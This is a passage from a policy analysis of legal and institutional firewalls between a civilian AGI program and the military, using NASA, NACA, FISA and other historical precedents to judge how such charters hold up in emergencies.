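The declaration changes the politics of the request much more than it changes the law. The table compares the Secretary's possible routes under this charter with those under a stricter one.

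| Route | Charter bans "weapons work" | Charter bans supplying any armed force or intelligence agency |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow reading of the ban | Probably open: handing over a finished model is arguably not weapons work | Closed, unless lawyers accept an implausible reading |
| An Economy Act order | Open if the narrow reading holds | Closed |
| A Defense Production Act order to the company storing the weights | Doubtful, and probably unnecessary | Doubtful, but the company might comply |
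| Economic sanctions powers | Closed: no foreign property is involved | Closed |
| A new act of Congress | Open | Open |
| A claim of constitutional power | Unnecessary | Available, but courts may reject it |

Under the first charter, the President can make the transfer without any emergency power. It requires only a legal opinion from the Justice Department and a director who accepts it. If the director refuses, the President can appoint someone else. The transfer could be finished within a week.

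Under the second charter, a President who did not want to go to Congress would have to rely on his constitutional powers or ignore the law. Someone would then have to sue, which the civilian agency would struggle to do. The Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that individual members of Congress generally can't sue over a loss of legislative power. The full House or Senate might have a better case, but a majority would have to want to bring it.

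The person most likely to challenge an emergency order is an engineer fired for refusing to copy the weights. Federal law protects most civil servants who refuse an order that would require them to break the law. But the usual remedy is reinstatement, and her replacement could copy the weights in the meantime. A company that supplied software to the program on condition of civilian use could also sue, but in government contract disputes courts usually award money rather than order the government to stop.

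Youngstown shows how fast the courts can move. Truman announced the seizure on the evening of 8 April 1952, and the steel companies' lawyers reached a judge that night. The next day a judge declined to block the seizure. Another judge ruled for the companies on 29 April, and the Supreme Court decided the case on 2 June, 55 days after the order. Truman returned the mills the same day.

Copying the weights could take less than half an hour. The steel companies also knew at once that they had lost their mills, while the engineer in this example might be one of a few people who had seen the letter. She would need a lawyer with a clearance, or a judge willing to act on very little information. Judges also hesitate to block the armed forces in an emergency. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training because it gave great weight to the Navy's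 judgment about readiness.

A more recent dispute, over Trump's use of military money for a border wall, went much more slowly. Opponents sued in February 2019. In July the Supreme Court let the spending continue while the case went on, and it had still not decided whether the spending was legal when President Biden stopped construction in January 2021. In the AGI case, a court that ruled after two years could forbid further transfers and order the Pentagon to delete its copy, but nobody outside the Pentagon could confirm that it had deleted every copy.

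### Writing a charter for emergencies

A charter could state that nothing in the National Emergencies Act, the Defense Production Act, the Economy Act or any other law permits a transfer that the charter forbids. The President would then find it hard to claim that Congress had not addressed the conflict. The words "or any other law" are essential because no list will be complete. A drafter could easily forget the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the President put communications facilities under a department's control during a war or the threat of one.

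The clause cannot bind a later Congress, which could authorize a transfer in a few lines of a defense bill. The charter could include a provision calling for any later exception to mention the charter by name. Courts would not treat that provision as binding, but it would make an accidental exception less likely.

An expiry date would limit emergency access to a hosted model but would do little to limit possession of the weights. Only Congress should be able to extend emergency access, because presidents have renewed their own emergencies for decades.

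A required vote would put the decision on record before the transfer. The charter could guarantee a vote in both houses within three days and limit debate so that a minority could not block it. Congress can act quickly when it agrees on the danger. It declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor and passed the First War Powers Act ten days later. If the reasons are secret, members could hear them in a closed session and then vote publicly on a short text.

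Rigid limits could still leave the country exposed. An attack might be over in hours, or might prevent Congress from meeting. If only the program's model could find the flaw an enemy was using, a President bound by a strict charter would have to choose between obeying the law and protecting the power grid. He would probably break the law, and most voters might approve. Abraham Lincoln suspended the right to challenge detention in court in April 1861, while Congress was away, and ignored the Chief Justice's ruling against him. Congress authorized suspension two years later. Even a well-justified violation of the charter would set a precedent that made it easier to break again for weaker reasons.

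The charter could reduce this danger by allowing 30 days of hosted access on the President's written order, while still requiring a vote of Congress to transfer the weights. The armed forces would get help within minutes, and Congress would have time to consider anything permanent. The exception should cover both defensive and offensive uses, because during an attack officials could argue for days about which was which.

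Hosted access fails if an enemy destroys the data center or cuts the connection. As a backup, the program could keep an encrypted copy of the weights at a military site, with one key held by a civilian official and the other by an officer. A determined President could still order the civilian to hand over the key, or replace an official who refused, but the order would have to go to someone who knew what the charter said.

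## Does a firewall only move military work elsewhere?

A charter's firewall could keep military work out of the civilian program through every emergency and still achieve little if the armed forces did that work elsewhere. This is called displacement.

### The displacement argument

A firewall closes one source of military AI but doesn't reduce the threats that make the armed forces want it. The Defense Department has its own money, laboratories and contractors, so it can build or buy what the civilian program refuses to supply. Its version would be classified from the start. Foreign scientists couldn't check the results, and the civilian program's oversight board would have no authority over it. The civilian program would also lose the power to set terms that it would have as a supplier. The country would end up with as much military AI as before, with less outside review, and would pay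 for two programs.

The fear of weaker review has some basis. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) found that the Pentagon keeps its inventories of AI systems secret and often hides even basic information about the systems from Congress and the public. The Pentagon has also sharply cut its efforts to test major weapons systems and assess the danger to civilians. Toh and Ayoub wrote the paper for the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for stronger safeguards, so it is not a neutral source.

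### A simple measure

The displacement rate is the amount of military work that appears elsewhere because of a firewall, divided by the amount that the firewall removes from the civilian program. A rate of 0 means the work disappears, and a rate of 1 means all of it moves. The rate can exceed 1 if a new military program takes on jobs that nobody would have asked the civilian program to do.

Suppose that, without a firewall, a civilian program would do 100 military jobs a year, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure, for an expected one serious failure a year. A firewall removes all 100 jobs from the program, and defense agencies then do 60 of them on their own. The displacement rate is 0.6, and the country does 40% less military work. But the defense agencies test less carefully, and each of their jobs has a 3% chance of a serious failure, so the expected number of serious failures rises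 to 1.8 a year.

In general, if p is the risk per job in the civilian program and q is the risk per job in the replacement, total risk rises whenever B/A is greater than p/q. In the example, p/q is one third. A military program might be safer in some respects, such as guarding model weights against spies, and q would then be lower than p for that risk. A second program also adds some risk regardless of the number of jobs, because even one job may require another copy of the weights that someone could steal.

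The rate also depends on whether military work is measured in jobs or dollars. If the military builds its own data center to do 60 jobs, it may spend more than the civilian program would have spent on 100. The rate in dollars would then be above 1, even though less military work was being done.

### Military space spending beside NASA

The United States has long had separate civilian and military space programs. The Space Act of 1958 left defense activities with the Pentagon, and military programs grew alongside NASA. The figures below are in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation, and come from the government's *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*.

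| Fiscal year | NASA's space budget | Defense Department's space budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| 1965 | 5.14 | 1.57 |
| 1972 | 3.07 | 1.41 |
| 1982 | 5.53 | 6.68 |
| 1989 | 10.10 | 17.91 |
| 1998 | 12.32 | 12.36 |

Defense space spending more than tripled between 1959 and 1963, but some of that money went to projects older than NASA, so the increase may not all be displacement. The Air Force's reconnaissance satellite program already had a budget of $186 million in the summer of 1958, according to Peter Hays's essay in Dick and Launius's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). If NASA would never have run the spy satellites, they belong in neither A nor B.

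The largest increase in the table came in the 1980s, more than twenty years after the Space Act created NASA. President Reagan's military buildup explains it much better than the Act does.

The gap has recently become far wider. For fiscal year 2026, the administration requested $26.3 billion for the Space Force and assigned it another $13.8 billion from a separate act, according to Wilson (2025), in *FY 2026 Defense Space Budget*. For 2027, the U.S. Space Force announced a request of $71.1 billion, while the White House sought $18.8 billion for NASA. About $12 billion of the Space Force request depends on a further bill, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Poised for 80 Percent Funding Boost in 2027 Budget*. If Congress approved both requests in full, the Space Force would have nearly four times NASA's money. In 1965, during the Apollo program, NASA's space budget was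 a little over three times the Pentagon's.

Sources differ on how long NASA outspent national security space programs. Stephen Johnson, in the collection edited by Dick and Launius, dates NASA's lead from the early 1960s to the mid-1970s, but official budgets show it lasting until 1981. The difference may be due to Johnson counting ballistic missiles as part of national security space.

The displacement argument is stronger on secrecy. Before 1961 the Air Force gave reporters large packages of information ahead of its launches. The Kennedy administration cut these to terse statements. In March 1962 a classified directive banned press coverage of military launches and replaced project names with numbers. Hays thinks this created a lasting gap between what the public knew about NASA and what it knew about military space. But separation was probably not the cause, because the clampdown began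 with spy satellites, which the government would have wanted to hide with or without NASA.

### The Air Force's own astronauts

Military work can move elsewhere only if someone approves and pays for it. The Air Force repeatedly tried to start its own crewed spaceflight program, but every attempt failed. Dyna-Soar and the Manned Orbiting Laboratory got furthest.

Dyna-Soar officially began in November 1957, almost a year before NASA opened. It was a one-seat winged glider that would ride a rocket into space and land like an airplane, and its early supporters wanted it for bombing, reconnaissance and attacks on satellites. When Eisenhower gave human spaceflight to NASA, the Air Force made Dyna-Soar its top space priority. A House committee added $85.8 million that the administration had not requested.

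Defense Secretary McNamara refused to speed up Dyna-Soar. His analysts concluded that a modified version of NASA's Gemini spacecraft might do the military jobs better and more cheaply. In October 1963 he visited a contractor's plant in Denver and asked what the Air Force really wanted to do in space, and why. He left dissatisfied with the answers, according to Spires, and canceled the project on 10 December. The Air Force had spent about $400 million on it, almost as much as NASA spent on Mercury, its first crewed program.

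On the same day, McNamara gave the Air Force a different project, the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, where two astronauts would live and work for up to 30 days. By the time President Johnson approved full development in August 1965, reconnaissance had become a central task. The laboratory's telescope would distinguish details six to nine inches across. The Air Force planned five crewed flights, starting in 1968, for $1.5 billion. By early 1969, the estimate had doubled and the first crewed flight had slipped to 1972. That June, after the government had spent $1.4 billion, the Nixon administration canceled the laboratory because the Vietnam War was straining the budget and unmanned satellites could do the essential work for less.

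Reconnaissance continued without astronauts after the Air Force's Manned Orbiting Laboratory was canceled. The National Reconnaissance Office had been developing an unmanned satellite, the KH-9, since 1965, originally as a backup to the laboratory. The office argued that the satellite made the laboratory unnecessary, and the first KH-9 flew in June 1971. No crewed flights moved from NASA to the Air Force, but canceling the laboratory probably did little to reduce military photography of Soviet territory.

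NASA's cooperation helped keep the Air Force out of crewed spaceflight. The Defense Department supplied 16 of the 49 experiments in the Gemini program, and critics of the Air Force's Manned Orbiting Laboratory complained that it duplicated NASA's plans for a space station. Without access to Gemini, the Air Force would have had a better case for its own spacecraft. This weakens the argument for a strict firewall, because letting some military work into the civilian program may have prevented a larger military one. But cooperation also made the Air Force's own program cheaper, since NASA gave the laboratory project three Gemini spacecraft, a simulator and help from its engineers.

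### What if NASA had never existed?

Without NASA, the Air Force might have run the whole American space effort. In 1958 it planned a first orbital flight by April 1960 and a moon landing by December 1965, at a projected total cost of $1.5 billion. The officers in charge would have had little reason to keep exploration separate from weapons, and military space work might have grown much larger than it did.

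Alternatively, Eisenhower and McNamara might have been just as skeptical of the Air Force as they were in reality. The country would have had its spy satellites but no moon landing, and about the same amount of military work.

We can't tell from the record which is right, because it contains no figure for A. Budgets give a rough idea of what the military did outside NASA, but not of how much military work NASA would have taken on without the Space Act's division. Sputnik, long-range missiles, spy satellites and NASA also arrived within a few years of each other, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one of them on spending. Comparing the United States with the Soviet Union doesn't show what NASA changed either. The Soviet Union had no civilian agency like NASA, and Johnson suggests that military spending dominated its space program even more than in the United States, but the two countries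 differed in too many other ways.

### What the Pentagon can already buy

Displacement would be easier in AI than it was in crewed spaceflight, because companies already sell frontier models to the Pentagon. In July 2025 the Pentagon hired OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to develop prototype AI agents for a range of missions. Toh and Ayoub report that it later certified Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok for its classified systems. Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon provide it with cloud computing under a 2022 contract worth up to $9 billion. Agreements for more sensitive defense and intelligence needs are reportedly worth tens of billions more. AI is still a modest part of a defense budget of about $1 trillion, so the Pentagon could spend much more on it.

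The department's 2026 break with Anthropic was close to an experiment in displacement. The department planned to replace Claude in all its classified work within about seven months, so the displacement rate for ordinary tasks was probably close to 1. The public record doesn't show whether the uses Anthropic had barred also moved to other suppliers. The National Security Agency's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos during the dispute suggests that a buyer may return to a supplier it has rejected if it can't find an equal product elsewhere.

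How much military work moves would therefore depend on how far the state program was ahead of the companies. If commercial models were nearly as good, the armed forces would lose little by being shut out, so they would have little reason to fight the charter and the firewall would be easier to keep. If the state program were years ahead, or had absorbed the leading companies, much less of the work could move, but the military would press much harder for access.

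Buying from industry doesn't always work either. In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for headsets that combine augmented reality with AI. The partnership never produced an effective prototype, and the Army has since handed the contract to Anduril.

### Chips, power and researchers

If commercial models were not good enough, the Pentagon would have to train its own and compete with the civilian program for scarce chips and power. The base model in the earlier example used 100,000 chips for about 290 days. Two programs working at that speed would need 200,000 chips and about 200 megawatts. If they had to split 100,000 chips equally, each model would take about 580 days.

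A chip shortage would probably hurt the civilian program more than the Pentagon, which can pay high prices and, while the Defense Production Act's priority powers remain in force, put its orders ahead of other customers'. Electricity is harder to get quickly, because a data center needs generators or a grid connection as well as money.

Researchers may be the tightest limit on a rival military program, since money alone can't quickly produce more people who know how to train the best models. The Army lost Wernher von Braun's rocket engineers to NASA in 1960. Hays writes that the transfer took the Army out of the space business, and that the Army needed decades to recover its enthusiasm. A civilian AGI program that employed most of the leading researchers could hold back a military rival in the same way, provided the law did not let the Pentagon borrow them. Many of the remaining researchers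 would be foreign nationals who couldn't get clearances, or people who refused to do military work.

These shortages could delay a military rival to the civilian model for years, but they would do little to prevent smaller projects, such as the armed forces fine-tuning a model they had bought.

### Would two programs race each other?

Two programs would probably race if each believed it would lose its budget or its role by finishing second. Each would then be tempted to shorten its safety tests. Secrecy would add to the temptation, because managers who can't see a rival's progress may assume the rival is ahead.

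A race inside one government should be easier to stop than a race between countries, since one President commands both programs and Congress funds them. McNamara showed that a single official with enough authority can end a competing project. A military program that only fine-tuned other people's models would also have no reason to race to train a new one.

Agreements between the programs themselves are less reliable. In late summer 1963, NASA and the Pentagon agreed to look for a joint project if either wanted a crewed station larger and more sophisticated than Gemini and Apollo. That autumn, the Pentagon's research chief proposed a four-person station. NASA officials, who wanted to protect their own plans, suggested that the Pentagon build something smaller and call it a laboratory. The Pentagon did so, and both agencies then maintained that the agreement did not apply.

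An AI agreement could instead set its limit in computing operations, which are harder to rename. For example, neither program could start a training run above 10^26 operations without telling the other and getting the President's approval. The civilian program would still need the right to inspect the military's data centers. Otherwise, it would have to rely on the Pentagon's account of what ran there.

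### What separation protects anyway

Even at a displacement rate of 1, a firewall can have benefits, because reducing military work is only one of its purposes.

A firewall can protect openness. NASA could publicize its launches while the Pentagon hid even the names of its own projects, and a single agency running both programs would probably have kept much more secret. An AGI program without military users could more easily publish its test results and admit outside inspectors. Small exceptions to the firewall put this openness at risk. NASA officials worried that the Pentagon's classified experiments on Gemini would damage the agency's peaceful image, but they accepted the experiments.

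Foreign partners benefit in a similar way. A government that joined a civilian program would know that a separate American military program existed, but it would not be sending its own money, data and scientists to it. It could still object that ideas pass between the two programs.

Separation also helps with recruitment, since people who refuse to work on weapons could join the civilian program. But if the most cautious researchers all chose the civilian side, the military program might have nobody left to object to a reckless plan, in which case the firewall would have raised q.

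Finally, a separate program can keep its money for its civilian mission. The Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration, points out that none of NASA's budget pays for defense or intelligence programs. Keeping the program separate helps prevent its money from being diverted, but its budget can still be cut. The 2027 budget request would reduce NASA's funding by 23% in a year when the Space Force's would rise by almost 80%.

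These benefits don't address the danger of military AI. If reducing that danger is the main reason for a firewall, Congress would also have to regulate the military work that moves elsewhere. It could require defense agencies to meet the civilian program's testing standards and let the same cleared inspectors examine both civilian and military work. The armed forces would resist, and the inspectors would struggle to find projects that nobody told them about. But if such rules brought the risk per job in the hypothetical example back down from 3% to 1%, the 60 displaced jobs would cause an expected 0.6 serious failures a year, fewer than without a firewall.

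## How firewalls have fared in security crises

The benefits of separation last only as long as the firewall does. A war or an attack gives the armed forces their best argument for removing it. A firewall can survive such a crisis at three levels:

- The text stands: the law, treaty or rule keeps its wording.
- The direction of the work stays civilian: civilians still decide what the staff do.
- The military gains no new access: defense agencies get no results, staff or equipment that they could not get before.

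The third level matters most, because a program can keep its charter and its civilian director and still give the air force its weights.

Governments can get around a firewall in four main ways. They can amend its text, which takes a vote, or reinterpret it, usually without one. They can give the military work to a parallel body and leave the civilian program alone, or the executive can redirect the program by emergency order. These methods matter most when the civilian program resists military work, which it doesn't always do.

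### NACA in the Second World War

The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the civilian research agency that became the core of NASA, had a weak firewall from the start. Its members first met in 1915 in the office of the Secretary of War, according to NASA's account of the founding. Military officers sat on the committee, and its charter did not forbid military work. NACA was civilian because it was independent, focused on fundamental research and habitually published its results. It published so freely that opposing aircraft in the war often had identical wing profiles, as Spencer (2024) points out in *A Wartime Necessity*.

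In August 1938 a committee studying NACA's wartime role recommended putting the agency under the Aeronautical Board, a joint Army and Navy body, in a national emergency. President Roosevelt approved a plan to do so on 29 June 1939, two months before war began in Europe. According to a NASA history of the agency (2024), the services never had to use the plan because NACA voluntarily gave their requests priority and postponed its own research.

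By late 1940, urgent military problems had displaced about half of NACA's fundamental research. A year later, just before Pearl Harbor and while the United States was still officially at peace, the agency reported to Congress that 71% of its work was on specific military projects.

Once the country was at war, NACA mostly tested and improved prototypes of military aircraft, a job the services had largely done themselves. It almost stopped issuing its two main series of open reports and wrote classified ones instead. In 1943 a senior NACA official, John Victory, said that all its research concerned immediate Army and Navy problems and that all the results were classified.

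Even NACA's staff became partly military. The draft authorities refused to exempt its researchers, so in early 1944 the agency and the services agreed that essential employees would join the armed forces, which would assign them to their old jobs. Within nine months, 1,646 people were working under this arrangement.

After the war, critics blamed NACA for falling behind Germany. Its defenders replied that the military had controlled the agency and kept it from doing fundamental research. The history only partly supports this convenient excuse. NACA chose to put military work first, but it could hardly have refused, because the services could have invoked the 1939 plan and NACA needed their help with the draft. The Army also told NACA to concentrate on engines already in production, and in 1943 the services turned down its request to build an airplane around its own jet engine design.

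NACA cooperated with the military but was still excluded from the most important new work, jet development. The services ran that work with private contractors, in effect creating a parallel body. They brought a British jet engine to the United States for General Electric to copy and did not tell NACA, which learned only through rumors that Bell Aircraft was building a jet airplane. One reason was a promise of secrecy to the British. Another, according to NASA's history, was that officers felt NACA had let them down by missing the importance of jets. A civilian AGI program that did whatever the military asked in a crisis could likewise be excluded from work on the next generation of models.

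NACA recovered some of its independence. The Aeronautical Board fell into disuse in 1943, and the government abolished it in 1947. In March 1946, with the services' agreement, NACA adopted a policy that gave it fundamental research and left development to industry and evaluation to the military. But George Mead, NACA's former vice chairman, complained that it had become "a service station for the Army and Navy". Its chairman, Jerome Hunsaker, broadly agreed, but expected military requests for testing to continue because NACA owned some unique equipment. From 1948 the military was the largest bloc on NACA's main committee, with five of the 17 seats. Day notes that the Air Force and NACA ran many joint projects throughout the 1950s.

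Congress never rewrote NACA's mission, but in practice civilians lost control of its work during the war and later regained only part of it. The military gained more access during the war and kept much of that access afterward.

### The "wall" between intelligence and prosecution

The other case concerns a barrier inside the Justice Department. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 lets a special court approve secret wiretaps of foreign powers and their agents. The Act's conditions are looser in some ways than those for an ordinary criminal wiretap. For example, an order against an American could last 90 days instead of 30. Prosecutors might therefore be tempted to use intelligence wiretaps to build ordinary criminal cases.

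The Act originally required a senior official to certify that "the purpose" of the surveillance was to obtain foreign intelligence. In 1980 an appeals court, ruling on a wiretap that predated the Act, held that the government could wiretap without a warrant only while it was "primarily" seeking intelligence. Other courts applied a similar test to the Act itself, and the Justice Department adopted it during the 1980s.

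Attorney General Janet Reno then put the barrier into written rules. *Procedures for Contacts Between the FBI and the Criminal Division* (Reno, 1995) required the FBI to notify the department's prosecutors when an intelligence investigation uncovered signs of a serious federal crime. The prosecutors could advise the FBI on keeping a prosecution possible, but they could not tell it how to run or expand the surveillance. The FBI had to log every contact, and the department's intelligence lawyers could take part in the discussions.

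These rules allowed a fair amount of cooperation, but officials came to apply them much more strictly. The intelligence lawyers acted as a "wall" between the FBI and the prosecutors. An internal report in 2000 and a government audit in July 2001 both found that fear of how the courts might rule was hindering necessary coordination. The Department of Justice's August 2001 memorandum, *Intelligence Sharing*, clarified the policy but left the 1995 procedures in effect.

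The attacks of 11 September came a few weeks later. The 9/11 Commission found that FBI officials who misunderstood the rules had kept criminal investigators out of the search for one of the future hijackers that August. No one can know whether those investigators would have found him in time, but the barrier now looked like a cause of the disaster.

President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, gathering foreign intelligence had to be "the purpose" of surveillance, and the Justice Department had asked Congress to change this to "a purpose". Congress chose "a significant purpose" and added a clause letting intelligence officers coordinate with law enforcement. Only one senator voted against the bill.

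The surveillance court resisted for a year. In November 2001 it made the 1995 procedures binding in all its cases for the first time. In March 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft issued new procedures that allowed a full exchange of information and advice, and his department asked the court to drop the "wall" in every case it had handled. The court's 17 May opinion, *In re All Matters Submitted to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (Lamberth, 2002), accepted the new procedures only with changes that kept much of the wall. Prosecutors still could not recommend starting or expanding surveillance.

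The government appealed to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which had never heard a case before. At the hearing, the government's lawyer called the barrier "increasingly destructive" and said it had "hamstrung the President" (hearing transcript, 2002). In *In re Sealed Case*, decided on 18 November 2002, three judges agreed with the government. They held that the 1978 Act had never required the barrier and that the Patriot Act had in any case removed the "primary purpose" test. They also found that the new wording did not violate the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summary).

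The judges still barred the government from using the Act solely to gather evidence for a prosecution, or to investigate ordinary crimes unconnected with foreign intelligence. This limit is easy to satisfy, because officials need only have a realistic option besides prosecution, and the court judges their purpose by what a senior official certifies. Civil liberties groups had filed briefs against the government, but the government was the only party to the case, so there was no losing party to appeal.

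This barrier separated two functions of government, and the FBI worked on both sides of it. It was not meant to keep the armed forces out. The barrier existed to protect people's rights, and a court reviewed every application. An AGI program's firewall would have no such court unless Congress created one.

The comparison is closer on wording. Surveillance served two purposes, and the rule depended on which one was primary. Congress removed that rule by changing a few words, and it could remove a charter's requirement that an AGI program do "primarily" civilian work in the same way. The review judges also thought the surveillance court might have exceeded its constitutional powers by regulating how the Justice Department organized its own staff. Judges who took that view would probably do little to protect a firewall that existed only in an agency's internal procedures.

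The case is also a warning against applying a firewall more strictly than its text requires. Excessive caution before 2001 made it easy to argue afterwards for removing the whole barrier.

### Sputnik and a civilian answer

The alarm over Sputnik in October 1957 was largely about weapons. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could probably also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space* (Wilkinson, 2024) quotes Senator Richard Russell telling Congress that the Russians had "the ultimate weapons". When the budget director predicted that people would forget the satellite within six months, the former American minister to Luxembourg replied that "in six months we may all be dead". Wilkinson adds that many Americans did not share the panic.

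Congress created a civilian space agency, though a military program would have been the natural outcome. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of space in American foreign policy, explains the split between civilian and military programs partly as an attempt to reassure the Soviets.

The generals lost little in the split because they kept their own missile programs. In an AGI crisis, the military could want the same model that reassured the public about the country's technology.

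NASA's firewall was created in response to Sputnik, so that crisis did not test it, but events in the 1970s partly did. *The Province of All Mankind* describes a wider American policy of restraint in space, including on weapons, that lasted only about twelve years. In late 1975 the Soviet Union resumed testing anti-satellite weapons. American spending on the Space Defense program rose from $100,000 in 1974 to more than $41 million in 1978. In 1977 the Air Force awarded a $58.7 million contract to begin developing a new anti-satellite weapon. NASA remained a civilian agency throughout because the Pentagon did the weapons work itself.

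### The cases compared

The table also includes precedents from earlier sections. Times run from the start of the crisis or, for the world wars, from America's entry.

| Firewall | Crisis | Route | Time until the change | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian control of poison gas research | First World War | Emergency order | 14 months | Nothing |
| NACA | Second World War | Voluntary, with an emergency order in reserve | Began before US entry | Legal mission, some independent research |
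| Civilian ship inspection | Second World War | Emergency order | Under 3 months | The work, though the Coast Guard kept it |
| US space exploration | Sputnik, 1957 | None: Congress created NASA | Under 10 months | Civilian direction |
| US restraint on space weapons | Soviet tests, 1975 | Parallel body | About 2 years | NASA's civilian direction |
| Japan's peaceful-use rule | North Korean missile, 1998 | Reinterpretation, then a new law | 4 months, then 10 years | The wording, until 2008 |
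| Surveillance barrier | September 2001 | Amendment, then a court ruling | 45 days, then 14 months | A ban on surveillance solely for prosecution |
| ESA's convention | Invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Reinterpretation | 3 years 9 months | The wording, civilian exploration |
| EU civil-only research | Invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Amendment, still a proposal | 3 years 5 months to the proposal | The rule, until at least the end of 2027 |

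The military often gained access while a firewall's wording stayed the same, as it did at NACA, in Japan and at ESA. In the surveillance case, Congress changed the wording first, probably because a court was enforcing it. The military most clearly failed to get what it wanted in human spaceflight, which the Air Force never took from NASA.

Japan and ESA had both begun to reinterpret their rules long before the crises in the table, so the crises alone do not explain every change.

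### Are failures easier to find?

Firewalls probably fail less often than the table suggests, because a failure leaves behind laws, court rulings, hearings and angry articles, while a firewall that holds may leave nothing to write about. Suppose that 40 firewalls go through a crisis and 10 fail. If historians write about nine of the failures but only six of the 30 survivors, a reader will find nine failures in 15 cases and conclude that 60% fail, when the true rate is 25%.

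Some firewalls have survived security crises. CERN's ban on military work has remained unchanged through the Cold War and the invasion of Ukraine. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 forbids military bases and maneuvers on the continent, and when Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, they did not extend the war into the treaty area, although both claim the same part of Antarctica. But neither CERN nor Antarctica had much military use, so these cases are stronger evidence that firewalls in general can last than that a firewall around something as useful as AGI would.

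There is also a bias in the other direction, because a government can breach a firewall in secret, and outsiders will count it as intact until the records are declassified. In 1965, most people would have thought NASA was cleanly separated from the spy satellite agencies. Nobody can say which bias is larger, so a failure rate calculated from this table would mean very little.

### What went with survival

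Low military demand is the feature that best fits the firewalls that survived, but lawmakers can't write it into an AGI charter. Military demand was low for CERN and Antarctica, and for human spaceflight once the Air Force had failed to find a convincing use for astronauts.

NASA also benefited because the Pentagon could build its own satellites and missiles, and because Eisenhower and Kennedy both wanted a civilian space agency. By contrast, Roosevelt approved the plan that put NACA under a military board, and Bush's Justice Department asked Congress to weaken the surveillance barrier.

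Statutes did only slightly better than internal rules. Ashcroft could replace the 1995 procedures with a memorandum, though he needed a court to accept the change. Changing the Act required a vote of Congress, which came within weeks because almost every senator agreed. A statute offers more protection in a slow crisis, when the public has time to disagree, than in the weeks after an attack.

It is harder to judge whether flexibility helps a firewall last. NACA gave the military nearly everything it asked for, and both the agency and its charter survived the war. The surveillance barrier became rigid and then collapsed. A firewall with a narrow emergency exception might therefore last longer than an absolute one, but NACA survived by giving up most of what made it civilian. The table covers few cases, and several of these features often occur together, so it can't show which of them affected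 the outcomes.

### Could an AI crisis move faster?

Much of the time in these cases went into moving people and putting up buildings. NACA's California laboratory began research in October 1940, 14 months after Congress approved it. Its engine laboratory in Cleveland took about two years. A trained model needs no new building, and an official could have its weights copied or give military jobs the whole computing queue within hours. Even the Patriot Act, which passed very quickly for a major law, took Congress 45 days.

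Military use would spread somewhat more slowly, because a defense agency would have to install the model on its own networks, test it and train people to use it. Even replacing Claude with other language models was due to take the Pentagon about seven months. But copying the model, which can't be undone, would happen at the start.

An AI crisis could also develop slowly, as a rival country's models catch up over a year or two. That would be more like the experience of NACA, which made much of its shift to military work before the attack on Pearl Harbor. No single military request may seem worth refusing, and by the time war comes there may be little civilian work left to protect.

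NACA at least told Congress how much of its work was military. An AGI program could report the military share of its staff and computing time every quarter, and its charter could require a vote of Congress before that share rose above, say, 20%. Legislators frightened by a rival's progress might well approve the increase, but they would have to vote before most of the program had become military.
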